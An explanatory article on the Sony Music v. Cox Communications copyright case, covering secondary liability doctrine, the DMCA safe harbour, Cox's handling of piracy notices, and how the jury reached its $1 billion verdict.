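# Sony Music's lawsuit against Cox and the $1 billion jury verdict

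## When is a company liable for someone else's copyright infringement?

*Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* is an American copyright case about whether an internet provider is liable for its customers' music piracy. In July 2018 Sony Music Entertainment and 52 other music companies (IP Update, *Yo-Ho-No Vicarious Liability for Online Piracy Without Financial Benefit*, 2024) sued Cox Communications, a provider with about six million subscribers. These record labels and music publishers ("the labels") complained that Cox kept selling internet access to people whose connections were repeatedly reported for illegal file sharing. A Virginia jury awarded them $1 billion in December 2019. A federal appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, cancelled the award in February 2024 but left Cox liable on one of two grounds. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that ground as well on 25 March 2026.

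The dispute was about when a company is liable for other people's copying. The labels did not accuse Cox itself of copying music.

### File sharing and IP addresses

Peer-to-peer software lets people copy files directly from one another's computers rather than from a central server. The labels' complaint concerned BitTorrent and similar methods, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. BitTorrent divides a file into small pieces, and a user downloads pieces from many other users at once while normally uploading those that have already arrived. Someone who downloads a song this way therefore usually distributes it too.

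Computers that trade files directly need each other's IP addresses, the numbers used to route data across the internet. An investigator working for a copyright owner can join the exchange, record the other participants' addresses, and look up which internet provider each address belongs to. The investigator cannot look up the customer, because only the provider has the records that match an address to a subscriber's account.

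Even the provider does not learn who used the connection. A household, coffee shop or college dormitory ordinarily has one IP address and many users, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained, so a provider told of an illegal download at a coffee shop cannot work out which person was responsible. Some of Cox's connections served far more people. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in a separate opinion in the same case, mentioned hospitals, military bases, university housing and regional internet providers with thousands of customers of their own. A report of piracy therefore identifies the connection fairly reliably, but the person much less so. If the provider cuts off the connection, everyone who shares it loses access.

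### Direct and secondary liability

A copyright owner has the exclusive right to copy, adapt, perform and distribute the work. Anyone who does one of these things without permission, and without an exception such as fair use, commits direct infringement. Innocent intentions are generally no defence. In *Playboy Enterprises v. Frena*, a case from the early 1990s, a subscriber uploaded Playboy's photographs to a computer bulletin board. The court held the operator directly liable even though he may not have known about them, as U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* (2020) recounts. (Critics of that ruling doubt that the operator was the one who had distributed anything.)

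People who trade songs over peer-to-peer networks without permission are usually direct infringers, and copyright owners do sue them. But there are so many infringers that suing them one by one does little to reduce piracy, as the U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged. Owners have therefore also sued the companies whose products and services the infringers use.

Sony Music's claims against Cox depend on secondary liability, which is legal responsibility for infringement that someone else committed. The Copyright Act has no express rule on secondary liability, while the Patent Act makes liable anyone who actively induces patent infringement and some sellers of parts specially made for infringing use. In *Sony Corporation of America v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984), Justice John Paul Stevens reasoned that courts can still impose secondary liability in copyright cases because they hold people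 responsible for the acts of others in nearly every area of law.

Courts have long held companies liable for other people's copyright infringement. In *Kalem Co. v. Harper Brothers* (1911), a film company had made an unauthorised film of the novel *Ben Hur* and sold it to distributors, who arranged public showings. The Supreme Court held the film company liable for the distributors' showings because it had made and advertised the film for that use.

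The courts developed two doctrines from such cases. Under one, vicarious liability, a defendant is liable if it has the right and ability to supervise the direct infringer and profits directly from the infringement, even if it doesn't know about the infringement. The standard examples are dance halls, whose owners had to pay when a band they hired played music without a licence. The U.S. Copyright Office also cites a 1963 case in which a store leased floor space to a record seller who dealt in bootlegs. The court held the store liable because it could supervise the seller and took a share of the sales, although it had no actual knowledge of the bootlegging.

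A company can be contributorily liable for infringement that it culpably helps or encourages. For decades, lower courts applied a test from *Gershwin Publishing v. Columbia Artists Management*, a 1971 decision by the federal appeals court in New York. Under that test, anyone who knows of the infringing activity and "induces, causes or materially contributes to" it is liable. Material contribution is the broadest of the three because, unlike inducement, it does not require encouragement. It can be any significant help, including help that the defendant also gives to law-abiding customers.

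Other appeals courts developed their own versions, and Morgan Lewis' *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), a law firm's analysis, compares several of them. On the West Coast, the Ninth Circuit held that the operator of a computer system could be liable if it actually knew that specific infringing material was available on the system, could take simple measures to prevent further damage, and kept providing access. The Seventh Circuit, in Chicago, compared contributory infringement to the crime of aiding and abetting. Under the New York and West Coast formulas, a defendant that knew enough and kept helping could be liable even if it never wanted anyone to infringe.

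The labels sued Cox for both vicarious and contributory infringement, which require quite different evidence. Vicarious liability depends on the defendant's control over the infringement and financial gain from it, while contributory liability depends largely on what the defendant knew or intended.

### The Betamax case

Before 2026 the Supreme Court had decided two cases on contributory liability under the current Copyright Act, passed in 1976. In the earlier one, Universal City Studios and Walt Disney Productions sued Sony, the electronics company whose group now also owns Sony Music, over its Betamax home video recorder. They sought damages, a share of Sony's profits, and an order to stop it making and selling the machine, but asked for nothing from the people who had taped their programmes. Sony won at trial in 1979, lost on appeal in 1981, and won in the Supreme Court in January 1984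 by five votes to four.

The outcome depended largely on how people used their recorders. Each side had surveyed several hundred owners in 1978, and both surveys found that most used the machine mainly for "time-shifting", which meant recording a programme, watching it once later and erasing it. A substantial number had also built up libraries of tapes, which helped the studios. In Sony's survey, sports made up 7.3% of all recording, and representatives of professional baseball, football, basketball and hockey testified that they did not object to it. The two studios together held well under 10% of the television market, so banning the recorder would have affected many programmes that were not theirs.

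Stevens, writing for the majority, took his rule from patent law. A company that sells a "staple article of commerce", meaning an ordinary product with substantial lawful uses, does not become a contributory infringer just because some buyers use it unlawfully. Otherwise patent and copyright owners could control the sale of goods their rights do not cover. Copying equipment therefore need only be "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". This standard is generous because a product can meet it even if most buyers use it unlawfully. The majority declined to say how much lawful use would be enough.

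Time-shifting, or recording programmes at home to watch later, met the legal standard however it was interpreted. Many broadcasters were content for viewers to record their programmes. The majority held that recording without consent was also lawful, as fair use, because viewers were not copying for profit and the studios had not shown that the practice was likely to harm them.

The ruling also dealt with knowledge, which later mattered for internet providers. The studios could show only that Sony should have known that some customers might copy illegally, and Sony's contact with those customers ended when it sold them the Betamax. Stevens contrasted this with lower-court cases in which the defendant had a continuing relationship with the infringer, could control the use of the work, and had authorised that use without the copyright owner's permission. An internet provider fits neither description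 well, because it deals with its subscribers every month and can disconnect them, unlike Sony, but does not authorise them to pirate music.

### *MGM v. Grokster*

Peer-to-peer software brought the issue back to the Supreme Court in 2005. A group of 28 entertainment companies led by the film studio Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer (MGM) had sued Grokster and StreamCast, which distributed file-sharing programs. Users could exchange any kind of file, but they mostly exchanged copyrighted music and films. Unlike Napster, an earlier service that lost a similar lawsuit, Grokster and StreamCast ran no central index of the files on offer, so they had little part in what users did after installing the software. Two lower courts ruled for them without a trial because the software, like the Betamax, had lawful uses.

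All nine justices disagreed. Justice David Souter wrote that a company is liable for users' infringement if it distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright", even if the device also has lawful uses. Under this rule, called inducement, the plaintiff has to prove the company's object through clear statements or other active steps to encourage infringement. The evidence in this case included the companies' marketing of their programs to Napster's users.

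The Supreme Court held that MGM had enough evidence of inducement to overturn the judgment for Grokster and StreamCast, as the law professor Eric Goldman points out in *Grokster Supreme Court Ruling*. Summaries of the case often say the Court found Grokster liable, which slightly overstates the ruling. Grokster closed in November 2005 under a $50 million settlement, and a trial court held StreamCast liable in 2006.

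The justices disagreed about how the Betamax rule applied to file sharing. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg and two colleagues saw too little evidence that people used the software lawfully. Justice Stephen Breyer and two others, including Stevens, thought there was about as much lawful use as there had been of the Betamax. The remaining three took no side. Ginsburg's concurring opinion also included a short summary of the law that later became important. She wrote that contributory liability can rest on actively encouraging infringement through specific acts, or on distributing a product that people use to infringe and that is not capable of "substantial" or "commercially significant" lawful uses. She did not write that these were the only two grounds, but the Supreme Court treated them that way in 2026.

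That left open whether a company is liable if it knows that a particular customer infringes and keeps serving that customer without encouraging the infringement. Souter wrote in *Grokster* that the Betamax case had not displaced other theories of secondary liability, nor ruled out fault-based rules from the common law, the body of law that judges make case by case. This suggested that inducement and the Betamax rule did not cover every case in which a company could be liable. But he also wrote in a footnote that if a device has substantial lawful uses, a court cannot find contributory infringement merely because the company failed to take steps against infringement, without other evidence of intent.

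The footnote comes close to describing an internet provider that ignores complaints, but it was about a device. A distributor whose program is already on a user's computer has less power over that user than a provider has over an account. Lower courts generally kept applying their knowledge-based tests. The U.S. Copyright Office and Morgan Lewis both note that these courts disagreed on whether inducement was a separate doctrine or a kind of contributory infringement.

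### The safe harbour

Congress had meanwhile given internet companies a defence of their own. By the mid-1990s these companies had reason to worry about liability. After the *Frena* ruling against a bulletin board, a California court allowed a contributory claim to go ahead against Netcom, which only supplied a bulletin board's internet access. The court found that Netcom may have known enough about a user's infringing posts and may have been able to prevent further damage. In 1995 a government working group recommended holding service providers liable for their users' infringement. A bill based on its proposals stalled, partly because the industries involved could not agree on service providers' liability.

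The compromise came in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, which added section 512 to the copyright statute. Congress left the rules on secondary liability to the courts, but it protected providers from damages if they met certain conditions, whatever rules the courts adopted. This protection is called the "safe harbour".

Section 512 covers four kinds of activity, and the one that matters for Cox is carrying data. Under section 512(a), as printed in U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*, a provider owes no money for infringing material that it transmits, routes or provides connections for, if all of the following are true:

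- someone else started the transmission
- the process is automatic, and the provider does not select the material
- the provider does not choose the recipients, except by responding automatically to another person's request
- no copy stays on the network in a form that outsiders can ordinarily reach, or for longer than the transmission needs
- the provider does not change the content

Ordinary internet access easily meets these conditions. Section 512(i)(1)(A) sets a harder one, which applies to all four activities. The provider must adopt and "reasonably" implement a policy of terminating repeat infringers' accounts "in appropriate circumstances", and must tell its subscribers about the policy. Section 512 does not define "repeat infringer" or "appropriate circumstances", or set a number of complaints after which a provider must act. A provider must also accommodate any standard technical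 measures that copyright owners use to identify or protect their works.

Many other rules that people associate with the DMCA do not apply to a company that only carries data. Websites that store users' uploads must remove infringing material promptly after a proper notice from the copyright owner. An access provider stores nothing it could remove, and the U.S. Copyright Office confirms that it can qualify for the DMCA's protection without taking part in that process. It also does not have to monitor its network for piracy. If it qualifies, a court can still order it to close a specified infringer's account or block a specified foreign site, but cannot make it pay damages.

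The section 512 safe harbour is optional. A provider that never terminates an account loses this defence but does not violate the section. Under section 512(l), failing to qualify "shall not bear adversely" on a provider's argument that its conduct was not infringing. The House Commerce Committee wrote in 1998 that a provider outside the safe harbour "is not necessarily an infringer", and that courts would judge it under the ordinary rules of direct, vicarious and contributory liability.

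The value of the safe harbour therefore depends on how strict the ordinary liability rules are. An access provider has a much stronger reason to keep a working termination policy if knowingly serving an infringer is enough to make it liable. Two justices objected to the 2026 ruling partly because it weakened that incentive. Cox could not use the safe harbour in its defence because the Fourth Circuit had held in an earlier lawsuit that Cox had not reasonably implemented a policy against repeat infringers during the period in question.

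## Why did the record labels sue Cox?

Record companies had first tried suing the people who shared files. Steven Marks, who was general counsel of their trade association, the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), until 2018, testified about those cases in the Cox trial. He said that suing individuals from 2004 to 2008 was less straightforward than it might seem, because the companies did not know who was using the file-sharing software. Some internet providers, including Cox, identified a customer only when a court ordered them to. His testimony appears in the *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, which Cox filed with the Supreme Court in August 2024 and which reprints the lower courts' opinions. Suits against individuals could also take years. Appeals courts were still ruling on those against Joel Tenenbaum and Jammie Thomas-Rasset in 2011 and 2012.

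The industry's win in *Grokster* put the companies behind file-sharing services out of business and sharply reduced piracy, according to Cox Communications' *Brief for the Petitioners* (2025), the provider's main written argument to the Supreme Court. But BitTorrent has no central hub that anyone can shut down, as the labels pointed out in their answer, Sony Music Entertainment's *Brief for Respondents* (2025). The remaining target is the internet provider, which can warn customers or cut off their connections and usually has far more money than they do. Cox's parent company, Cox Enterprises, had revenue of $20 billion in 2016.

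The labels wanted internet providers to warn customers who shared music and disconnect those who kept doing it. They sent Cox notices for this purpose and eventually sued over how Cox handled them.

### *BMG v. Cox*

In November 2014, before the labels sued, the publisher BMG Rights Management and Round Hill Music sued Cox over about 1,400 musical compositions that Cox's customers had allegedly shared through BitTorrent. They alleged both contributory and vicarious infringement, as the labels later did.

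BMG's investigator, Rightscorp, used software to search websites that list torrents. Torrents are small files that contain no music but tell a BitTorrent program how to find the people sharing it. When the software found a torrent that appeared to include one of BMG's songs, it contacted the computers offering the files, recorded each computer's IP address, the time and the name of the song, and sent a notice to the internet provider.

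BMG's side said that Rightscorp sent Cox 2.5 million notices, according to *BMG Rights Management (US) LLC et al v. Cox Enterprises, Inc* (2015), a pre-trial ruling from the Eastern District of Virginia. Cox replied that Rightscorp had sent more than 500,000 of them after the lawsuit began. By then Rightscorp was also sending notices about computers that held as little as 10% of a torrent's contents, and that portion might not include the song in question. Seiver (2018), in *Appeals Court Affirmed Cox Not Eligible for DMCA Safe Harbor*, puts BMG's claim at 1.8 million notices.

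Rightscorp's notices also offered customers a legal release from the copyright owner for $10 or $20 per infringement, available through Rightscorp's website. Cox refused to process notices with settlement offers because its in-house privacy lawyer considered them improper and contrary to the "spirit" of the DMCA. When Rightscorp's first notice arrived on 9 March 2011, Cox asked the company to remove the offer. Rightscorp declined, and on 14 March Cox set its system to delete the company's emails automatically. That October, by Cox's account, Rightscorp sent as many as 24,000 notices in one day. Cox then blocked the emails at its server, after which it no longer had a record of receiving them.

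Cox understandably objected to passing on demands for payment. But by deleting the notices, it also avoided learning which customers they were about, and this hurt its case in court.

Judge Liam O'Grady of the federal court in Alexandria, Virginia, ruled in 2015 that Cox did not qualify for the safe harbour, and Cox went to trial that December without this defence. The jury found Cox liable for willful contributory infringement and awarded BMG $25 million, according to the TorrentFreak news report *Appeals Court Throws Out $25 Million Piracy Verdict Against Cox*. The jury did not find Cox vicariously liable.

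Cox appealed, and the Fourth Circuit ruled partly for each side in *BMG Rights Management (US) LLC v. Cox Communications, Incorporated* (2018), decided on 1 February 2018. The judges agreed with O'Grady about the safe harbour. Cox had to prove that it had reasonably implemented its policy, and its own emails suggested that it had not. The law firm Venable (2018) quotes the court's explanation that Cox's staff had concluded a subscriber should lose service after the next complaint, then declined to act because Cox did not want to lose the revenue. The court treated Cox's blanket refusal of Rightscorp's notices as further evidence.

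Cox had also argued that a "repeat infringer" is someone a court has repeatedly found to infringe. The Fourth Circuit rejected this reading, which would rarely have required a provider to disconnect anyone. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2018) found the loss of the safe harbour not very surprising, since Cox had almost completely failed to carry out its own policy.

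The Fourth Circuit overturned the $25 million award and ordered a new trial because of an error in O'Grady's jury instructions. He had allowed the jury to find Cox contributorily liable if Cox "knew or should have known" of the infringement, a phrase quoted in Mondaq's *Fourth Circuit Remands Closely Watched DMCA Case for Jury Instruction Errors*. The Fourth Circuit held that carelessness was not enough and that BMG had to prove at least willful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding the truth. BMG and Cox settled before the new trial. The labels' brief cites a stipulation, or agreement between the parties, filed in that case on 24 August 2018.

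### The labels file their own lawsuit

The labels had sued Cox a few weeks earlier, on 31 July 2018. Their lawsuit was separate from the retrial that the Fourth Circuit had ordered for BMG, although O'Grady presided over both cases and both concerned how Cox treated infringement notices in overlapping years. The labels sued over their own music and relied on a different investigator, MarkMonitor. Cox had accepted and processed MarkMonitor's notices, so there was no argument about deleted emails.

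BMG's claims ran from February 2012 to November 2014. Most of the labels sued over the period from 1 February 2013 to 26 November 2014, which falls within those dates. The courts had already decided that Cox had no safe harbour during that period, so the labels did not have to prove it.

The plaintiffs were sixteen record companies and thirty-seven music publishers. Both can have a claim over the same download, because a recorded song usually has one copyright in the composition and another in the recording. Nearly all the plaintiffs belonged to Sony Group of Japan, Universal Music Group of the Netherlands, or Warner Music Group. Their artists included Bob Dylan, Beyoncé and Eminem. O'Grady called the lawsuit "an exceptional undertaking supported by the largest members of the entire industry".

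The labels limited the case to accounts with three or more notices from MarkMonitor, which made it harder for Cox to describe the infringement as a series of isolated lapses. About 57,000 of Cox's six million subscribers, or just under 1%, were in this group, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cox to Supreme Court*, a trade news report.

### How MarkMonitor detected file sharing

The RIAA hired MarkMonitor to look for its members' music on the file-sharing networks BitTorrent, Gnutella, eDonkey and Ares. More than 90% of the notices in the case were about BitTorrent.

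When MarkMonitor found a new file, it first downloaded the whole file and checked it with Audible Magic, a service that identifies recordings by comparing their digital "fingerprints" with a reference database. A match supplied the artist, album and track.

MarkMonitor then linked this information to the file's hash value, a string of letters and numbers calculated from its contents. Two files with the same hash value almost certainly have the same contents. An expert for the labels put the chance of a false match at about one in a trillion trillion. MarkMonitor could therefore recognise other copies of the file without downloading them.

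MarkMonitor then looked for people sharing those copies. Its software connected to a user's computer in an exchange called a "handshake". This confirmed that the computer was online, running a file-sharing program, and downloading or distributing a file with a known hash value. The computer also reported how much of the file it had. MarkMonitor stored the results and sent the internet provider a notice with the IP address, the date and time, the hash value and the type of network. It sent Cox 163,148 of these notices during the claim period.

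Cox argued that this did not prove infringement. MarkMonitor had downloaded each file in full only once, so it had sent most notices on the strength of a handshake alone. It also had no way to observe a Cox customer exchanging files with anyone except MarkMonitor. In Cox's view, the labels had shown that customers had songs available to share, and not that they had actually shared them. Nor had the labels shown where the songs came from. A customer could have bought a track on iTunes and added it to BitTorrent later. (Distributing it would still have been illegal, but the customer would not have obtained it illegally.)

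O'Grady held that the jury could reasonably find infringement anyway. File-sharing networks give priority to users who upload while they download, so participants probably do both. The labels' experts also testified that over 99% of the material on these networks was pirated, which made the iTunes explanation implausible.

For about 15% of the subscribers in the case, the evidence was more direct. MarkMonitor recorded them with part of a file and later with all of it, which meant they had been downloading it. Cox's abuse team, which handled complaints, also had few doubts about such reports. Its head wrote in August 2010 that 99% of violations came from people using peer-to-peer software on purpose, rather than from malicious programs on their computers. By the time of the appeal, Cox no longer disputed that its subscribers had infringed the labels' works.

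Some of the accounts belonged to businesses. Cox argued that it should not be liable for what people did on those connections, but O'Grady disagreed. Business customers had also agreed not to infringe copyright, and their contracts allowed Cox to suspend them. In the Supreme Court, Cox warned that providers would have to disconnect homes, barracks, hospitals and hotels. The labels replied that Cox had presented no evidence at trial that any subscriber in the case was such an innocent bystander.

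### The thirteen-strike procedure

Every Cox customer accepted an Acceptable Use Policy, which prohibited copyright infringement and allowed Cox to suspend or close the account of anyone who broke it. Cox processed complaints with software called the Cox Abuse Tracking System (CATS). CATS read the IP address and date in each notice and opened a "ticket" for the customer's account. Cox's response then depended on how many complaints it had already counted against that account. The fullest description comes from the Eastern District of Virginia's 2015 ruling in the BMG case:

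| Complaint | Cox's response |
|---|---|
| 1st | No action |
| 2nd to 7th | Cox emailed a warning with the text of the copyright owner's notice |
| 8th and 9th | Cox restricted the connection to a single warning page; the customer could restore service by clicking a link |
| 10th and 11th | Cox suspended service until the customer phoned |
| 12th and 13th | Cox suspended service until the customer spoke to a more senior representative |
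| 14th | Staff reviewed the account and considered termination |

Other sources put the last step one complaint earlier. In his 2020 opinion in the labels' case, O'Grady wrote that the thirteenth notice made a customer eligible for termination. The law firm Wiley's *Fourth Circuit Orders New Trial in BMG v Cox Copyright Case* also describes Cox suspending the customer and considering termination at the thirteenth. Either way, termination was never automatic, and Cox's employees decided whether to close the account.

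Cox ignored the first complaint because, it said, a "substantial percentage" of accounts never received a second within six months. Other rules made it less likely that a customer would reach the end of the procedure:

- If several complaints about one account arrived on the same day, Cox counted only the first.
- If an account went six months without a complaint, the count went back to zero.
- Cox limited the number of accounts it would suspend in a day.
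- If Cox terminated customers and then took them back, they started again with no strikes.

A household that drew one complaint every seven months would therefore never have received a warning. Someone MarkMonitor reported many times in one evening would have moved up only one step.

Cox also limited how many complaints it would accept from each sender. The standard cap was 200 a day. Once a sender reached its cap, CATS closed further tickets without contacting the customers. Cox raised the RIAA's cap in stages and held it at 600, although the RIAA had asked for at least 800 or 1,000. Cox said it needed caps so that no single sender could overwhelm its staff.

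It is unclear how much difference the RIAA's cap on notices made. The 163,148 notices in the claim period average about 246 a day, so MarkMonitor cannot have reached a limit of 600 every day. O'Grady nevertheless wrote that the cap had significantly reduced the number of infringements and works in the lawsuit.

The staff were stretched, partly because of Cox's own decisions. The abuse team also dealt with spam, malware and phishing (fraudulent messages that try to obtain passwords). In April 2011 Cox cut the number of operations-centre employees handling abuse complaints from nine to four, and it rejected several requests for more staff. Cox did not dispute that it had made the procedure more lenient partly to reduce calls to the abuse team. Between 2008 and 2010 it raised the number of notices an account could receive before staff considered closing it.

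### Terminations and internal emails

The labels' simplest evidence was that Cox terminated far fewer subscribers for violating its Acceptable Use Policy than for not paying their bills. According to the Fourth Circuit's 2024 opinion, the totals during the claim period were 32 and over 600,000. The labels gave the second figure as 619,711.

The Fourth Circuit's description leaves unclear how many of the 32 were infringers, because the Acceptable Use Policy also covers other misconduct. O'Grady's summary of the labels' post-trial argument includes figures of 20 terminations for copyright infringement in the claim period, and 32 in 2013 and 2014. By any of these figures, Cox hardly ever disconnected anyone for sharing music.

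Households also lost their connection when Cox cut them off for not paying, which weakened Cox's argument that internet access was too important to take away. The comparison with copyright infringement isn't perfect, because Cox knew from its own records who had not paid but could not tell who had shared a song.

The labels also had emails in which employees treated the size of a customer's bill as a reason to keep the customer. In March 2014, one employee advised colleagues to avoid terminating a customer who paid more than $400 a month, reasoning that if Cox cut off the internet service, the customer would probably cancel the other services too. In June, another wrote that a repeat infringer would probably offend again but should get another chance, adding, "He pays 317.63 a month." Both emails date from the claim period.

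Earlier emails describe what the labels called "soft terminations". In August 2009 Jason Zabek, the head of the abuse team, told the team's leaders that they could reactivate terminated customers after a stern warning. He explained that Cox still had to terminate customers to keep its safe harbour, but that it had met its obligation once it did so. In January 2010 he wrote that staff could turn these customers back on and restart their count. Another internal email summarised the approach as "DMCA = reactivate". Zabek was also openly hostile to the law, writing "F the dmca!!!" in February 2010.

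These remarks predate the infringement in the case by several years, so they are weaker evidence of what staff did in 2013 and 2014, but they show that Cox's managers understood what the safe harbour required. O'Grady cited them when Cox argued that no authority at the time suggested a provider could be liable for failing to terminate a subscriber. According to the labels, Cox also stopped terminating infringers once it had to make terminations last longer.

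### The claim that warnings stopped 98% of infringement

Cox replied that it had little need to disconnect people because most stopped infringing after a warning or suspension. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, Cox claimed that these measures ended 98% of identified infringement, but the Court did not decide whether that was correct. Cox's terms prohibited infringement, and it had set up its anti-piracy programme voluntarily. It also argued that the labels had expressly allowed other providers to behave in much the same way.

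In the lower courts, Cox had presented data on how much each step of the procedure reduced later infringement. The Fourth Circuit described the data as "purporting to show" that the steps worked. In the BMG case, Zabek had likewise said that the early steps dealt with the problem in the "vast majority" of cases.

The word "identified" limits Cox's claim, because Cox did not know what its customers were sharing unless someone complained. A customer who attracted no more complaints may have carried on without an investigator noticing. Cox's own practices also kept some repeat infringement out of its records, since it deleted or blocked Rightscorp's notices and closed tickets above the caps without acting on them. A success rate based on the complaints Cox counted would therefore tend to be too high.

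The labels dismissed the procedure as a sham. In their post-trial arguments, they said that Cox had understaffed it, given repeat infringers clean slates and kept serving nearly all of them. They also pointed out that Cox had received nearly 5.8 million infringement notices during the claim period, less than 3% of them from MarkMonitor. They stressed to the Supreme Court that Cox itself had called the subscribers in the case "habitual offenders".

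Even if the 98% figure were true, it would not have fully addressed the labels' complaint that customers kept infringing after Cox had received several notices. If Cox had stopped the infringement on 98% of the 57,000 accounts in the lawsuit, about 1,140 would still have been infringing, more than 35 times the 32 accounts it terminated.

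## How did the jury arrive at $1 billion?

The labels chose statutory damages, so they did not have to show how much money they had lost. A jury sets these damages for each infringed work, within limits fixed by Congress. The total depended on how many works counted, whether Cox had infringed willfully, and what amount the jury thought fair for each work.

### Rulings before the trial

In August 2019 both sides asked Judge O'Grady for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on points where the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. The *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* reprints his decision, as amended on 27 November 2019. He decided two points in the labels' favour.

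One issue was whether the labels owned the music, and they submitted 15,313 files to show that they did. Cox objected that the paperwork had gaps, including about 1,715 works for which the only document was a printout from the Copyright Office's online catalogue. O'Grady accepted sworn statements from music executives instead, because Cox had no evidence that the labels were not the owners. But he upheld one of Cox's objections and excluded 78 works that the labels had registered too late to claim statutory damages. At the rate the jury later chose, those works would have added about $7.8 million to the award. By the time of the trial, the case covered 10,017 works.

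O'Grady also ruled that MarkMonitor's infringement notices proved that Cox knew about the infringement. Under the Fourth Circuit's decision in BMG's case, a provider must know enough about specific infringements to act on them. MarkMonitor's notices met this standard because Cox could match each one to an account and suspend that account. O'Grady contrasted them with the notices in *Luvdarts v. AT&T Mobility*, in which the owner of some multimedia messages had sent phone companies 150-page lists of titles. Those lists did not identify who had infringed, when, or even which titles they had copied.

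Cox replied that each notice named only one song, although a customer might be sharing others. O'Grady answered that Cox needed to know about the act of infringement, not have a list of every work involved. If it had dealt with the customer, it would have dealt with all the music in the file. This helped the music publishers in particular, because a recording contains a composition, so a notice about the recording was enough to prove knowledge for both.

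Cox tried to exclude its business customers from the lawsuit by citing *Cobbler Nevada v. Gonzales* (2018), in which a film company had traced piracy to an adult foster care home's internet connection. The Ninth Circuit held that the company could not sue the home's owner merely because the account was his. O'Grady thought the case protected account holders and had little to do with internet providers, which can act against an account without knowing who used it.

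These rulings left the jury to decide whether Cox's customers had infringed and whether Cox was liable. But the jury did not have to decide whether Cox knew about the infringement, which is half the test for contributory infringement.

### The trial and verdict

The twelve-day trial in December 2019 concerned only subscribers with three or more infringement notices, as the Fourth Circuit recounted in its appeal ruling, *Sony Music Entertainment v. Cox Communications* (2024). The labels relied heavily on Cox's internal emails and on how rarely it had disconnected infringers. They also presented evidence that peer-to-peer file sharing made up about 13% of Cox's network traffic.

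William Lehr, an economist who testified for the labels, described the harm piracy did to the whole music industry. He said the labels' own loss was impossible to calculate in dollars because nobody can count the copies that spread from one illegal upload.

Cox's financial expert, Christian Tregillis, calculated the labels' losses by assuming that people would otherwise have bought the songs from a shop such as iTunes for $0.79 to $1.29 each. In its main appeal brief, *Final Opening Brief for Defendants-Appellants* (2021), Cox put the total loss at $692,000. On liability, Cox said that its warnings and suspensions had stopped 95% of the infringers, though it later gave the Supreme Court a figure of 98%.

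The jury found Cox liable for both contributory and vicarious infringement of all 10,017 works. It also found that the infringement was willful, and awarded the labels $99,830.29 per work.

*Federal Jury Slams Cox Communications with $1 Billion Verdict for Copyright Infringement* (2020), by the law firm Haynes Boone, notes that this rate produces slightly more than $1 billion. The exact total is $1,000,000,014.93. Dividing $1 billion by the 10,017 works and rounding to the nearest cent gives the jury's rate. The jurors therefore almost certainly agreed on $1 billion first and then divided it by the number of works, although the statute sets damages per work.

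### The range of statutory damages

Section 504(c) of the Copyright Act allows between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. For 10,017 works, this gave the jury a very wide choice:

| | Per work | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | $750 | $7.5 million |
| Maximum without willfulness | $30,000 | $300.5 million |
| The jury's award | $99,830.29 | $1 billion |
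| Maximum with willfulness | $150,000 | $1.5026 billion |

The range does not depend on how many times people copied a work. A song that one Cox customer shared once counts as one work, and so does a song that thousands of customers shared.

The award could not have exceeded $300.5 million without a finding of willfulness. Cox said on appeal that the instructions let the jury find willfulness if Cox knew about the infringement. O'Grady had already decided before the trial that Cox knew. If Cox's description of the instructions is fair, O'Grady's ruling on the notices also did much to raise the maximum award fivefold. Cox did not challenge the instructions themselves on appeal.

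O'Grady told the jurors to award an amount that was fair under the circumstances. The factors they could consider included:

- the profits Cox earned because of the infringement
- the expenses Cox saved because of the infringement
- the circumstances of the infringement
- the need to punish Cox, if the infringement was willful

The parties' later arguments show that the jury could also consider the labels' lost revenue and the need to deter future infringement. The jurors had no formula for weighing the factors.

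The labels did not have to prove an actual loss because the Copyright Act lets owners claim statutory damages instead of their losses and the infringer's profits. The Supreme Court explained in *F. W. Woolworth Co. v. Contemporary Arts* (1952) that the law offers this alternative because the harm from copyright infringement is unusually hard to reduce to a formula. It added that a court may impose damages to uphold the law even if the infringement caused no injury and earned no profit. Even the statutory minimum would have given the labels $7.5 million, about eleven times the loss that Cox estimated.

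A jury rather than a judge chose the amount because the Supreme Court held in *Feltner v. Columbia Pictures Television* (1998) that the Seventh Amendment right to a jury in civil cases covers the amount of statutory damages.

### Cox's challenge to the size of the award

After the verdict, Cox asked O'Grady to order a new trial or reduce the award (remittitur). It also argued that so large an award violated its constitutional right to due process. O'Grady rejected these requests on 2 June 2020.

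The main criticism of the award was that it bore no relation to the harm. It was about 1,445 times the $692,000 that Cox said the labels had lost. Cox also said that its profits from the infringement were $376,262 by one measure and at most a fraction of $21.3 million by another. Statutory damages can far exceed such figures because they are awarded for each work infringed, and file sharing can involve thousands of works.

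Cox compared the $1 billion verdict with earlier ones. The largest award of statutory damages for copyright infringement to survive an appeal was $136 million, and all such awards from 2009 to 2016 totaled about $569 million.

BMG's $25 million verdict was the closest comparison, since it concerned the same company and similar conduct. The labels' award was 40 times larger, partly because they sued over about seven times as many works. The rest of the difference came from a higher award per work. At BMG's rate of $17,895 per work, the labels would have received about $179 million. O'Grady gave the comparison little weight, because every case has its own evidence and jurors. He also noted that this jury had found Cox vicariously liable, while BMG's had not. The Fourth Circuit removed that difference in 2024 when it overturned the finding of vicarious liability.

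The labels replied that Congress had set a range for each work but no limit on the total. The jury's figure per work was over $50,000 below the maximum, and the total was large because the lawsuit covered so much of the music industry's catalogue. The labels also argued that Cox's figures left out the wider damage from piracy, and that deterring a wealthy company requires a large penalty.

The $692,000 estimate was probably too low, because it priced the downloads like iTunes purchases and left out copies that other people went on to make. But even a loss a hundred times larger would be only about 7% of the award, so most of the $1 billion has to be justified as punishment or deterrence rather than compensation.

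O'Grady thought the award could punish Cox. Courts had long allowed statutory damages to punish willful infringers, and the jury had heard evidence that Cox put its own revenue ahead of its duties under copyright law. He also allowed the jury to consider Cox's wealth, including dividends of $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year.

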